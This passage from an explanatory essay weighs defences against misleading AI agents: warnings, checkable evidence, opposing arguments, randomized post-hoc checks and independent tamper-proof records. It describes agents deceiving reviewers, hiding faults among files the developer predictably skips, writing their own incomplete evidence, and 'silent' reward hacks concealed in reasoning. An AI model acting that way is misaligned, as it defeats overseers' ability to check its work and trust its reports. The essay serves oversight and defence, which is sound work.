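| Honest mistake | A list of effects from an ordinary program, and an opposing argument from a different model | Logs, a snapshot of the disk and reruns |
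| Text trained for approval | Evidence that the reader can check, and explanations rewarded for correct decisions | Reasoning kept away from the reward, and a record of any exceptions |
| Intent to deceive | Evidence that the agent can't write, and checks that it can't predict | Records that the agent can't alter, and several unrelated methods |

General warnings are the easiest defence to add, but they don't seem strong enough alone. Jones and colleagues told participants that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically. Without feedback, about nine in ten still gave in to the adviser on the question they had been unsure about. Marusich and colleagues cite research by Bo and others in which a permanent disclaimer tended to improve appropriate reliance, so warnings may help somewhat. But a general warning applies equally to every proposal, so it doesn't help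 the reader tell which one to refuse.

Checkable evidence is the best defence before a decision because it works against all three sources of error. But it has to come from a program the agent can't influence, since a deceptive agent could leave paths out of a list of affected paths if it wrote the list itself.

False claims are also harder to defend in a form that people can check. In one question, Jones and colleagues asked on which day a sourdough starter that doubles in size daily would be half as big as on day 10. The right answer is day 9. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it gave up its position in 54% of conversations. Across all the questions, models used mathematics less often when they argued for false answers. However, asking for a calculation won't expose every falsehood. GPT-5 never gave up its position in 702 conversations, though the researchers had by then removed the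 sourdough question and some others.

The evidence that opposing arguments help is weaker. They might expose a mistake or an omission, but Palod and colleagues' test of them was inconclusive. Jones and colleagues found that people who were unsure of an answer were about as easy to persuade of a falsehood as of the truth, so two skilled arguments might leave them guessing. An opposing argument is most useful when it points to something the reader can check, such as "this folder contains 614 links". It also needs to come from a writer that doesn't tend to miss the same things as the first model.

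Checks guard better against deception when the developer chooses them at random after the agent has finished. In the earlier example, an agent hid five faults among 100 files and knew which 20 the developer always read, so the developer had no chance of finding one. If the developer instead chose 20 files at random after the agent had finished, the chance of finding at least one fault would rise to 68%, without reading any more files.

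Investigators need checks that don't depend on one another. An investigator might read the chain of thought, ask a model to summarise it, run a monitor on it and resample its sentences. All four checks depend on the same text, so if training has removed the evidence from it, a false account could pass them all. A log that the agent can't alter, a snapshot of the disk and a rerun with one fact changed are better additions because they can fail for different reasons. Google could detect the silent hacks because it looked at the solutions as well as the reasoning.

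Companies can help by recording, for every model, whether any reward depended on its reasoning and, if so, during which part of training and for what share of runs. An investigator could then decide how much weight to give a chain of thought that never mentions the suspected cause.
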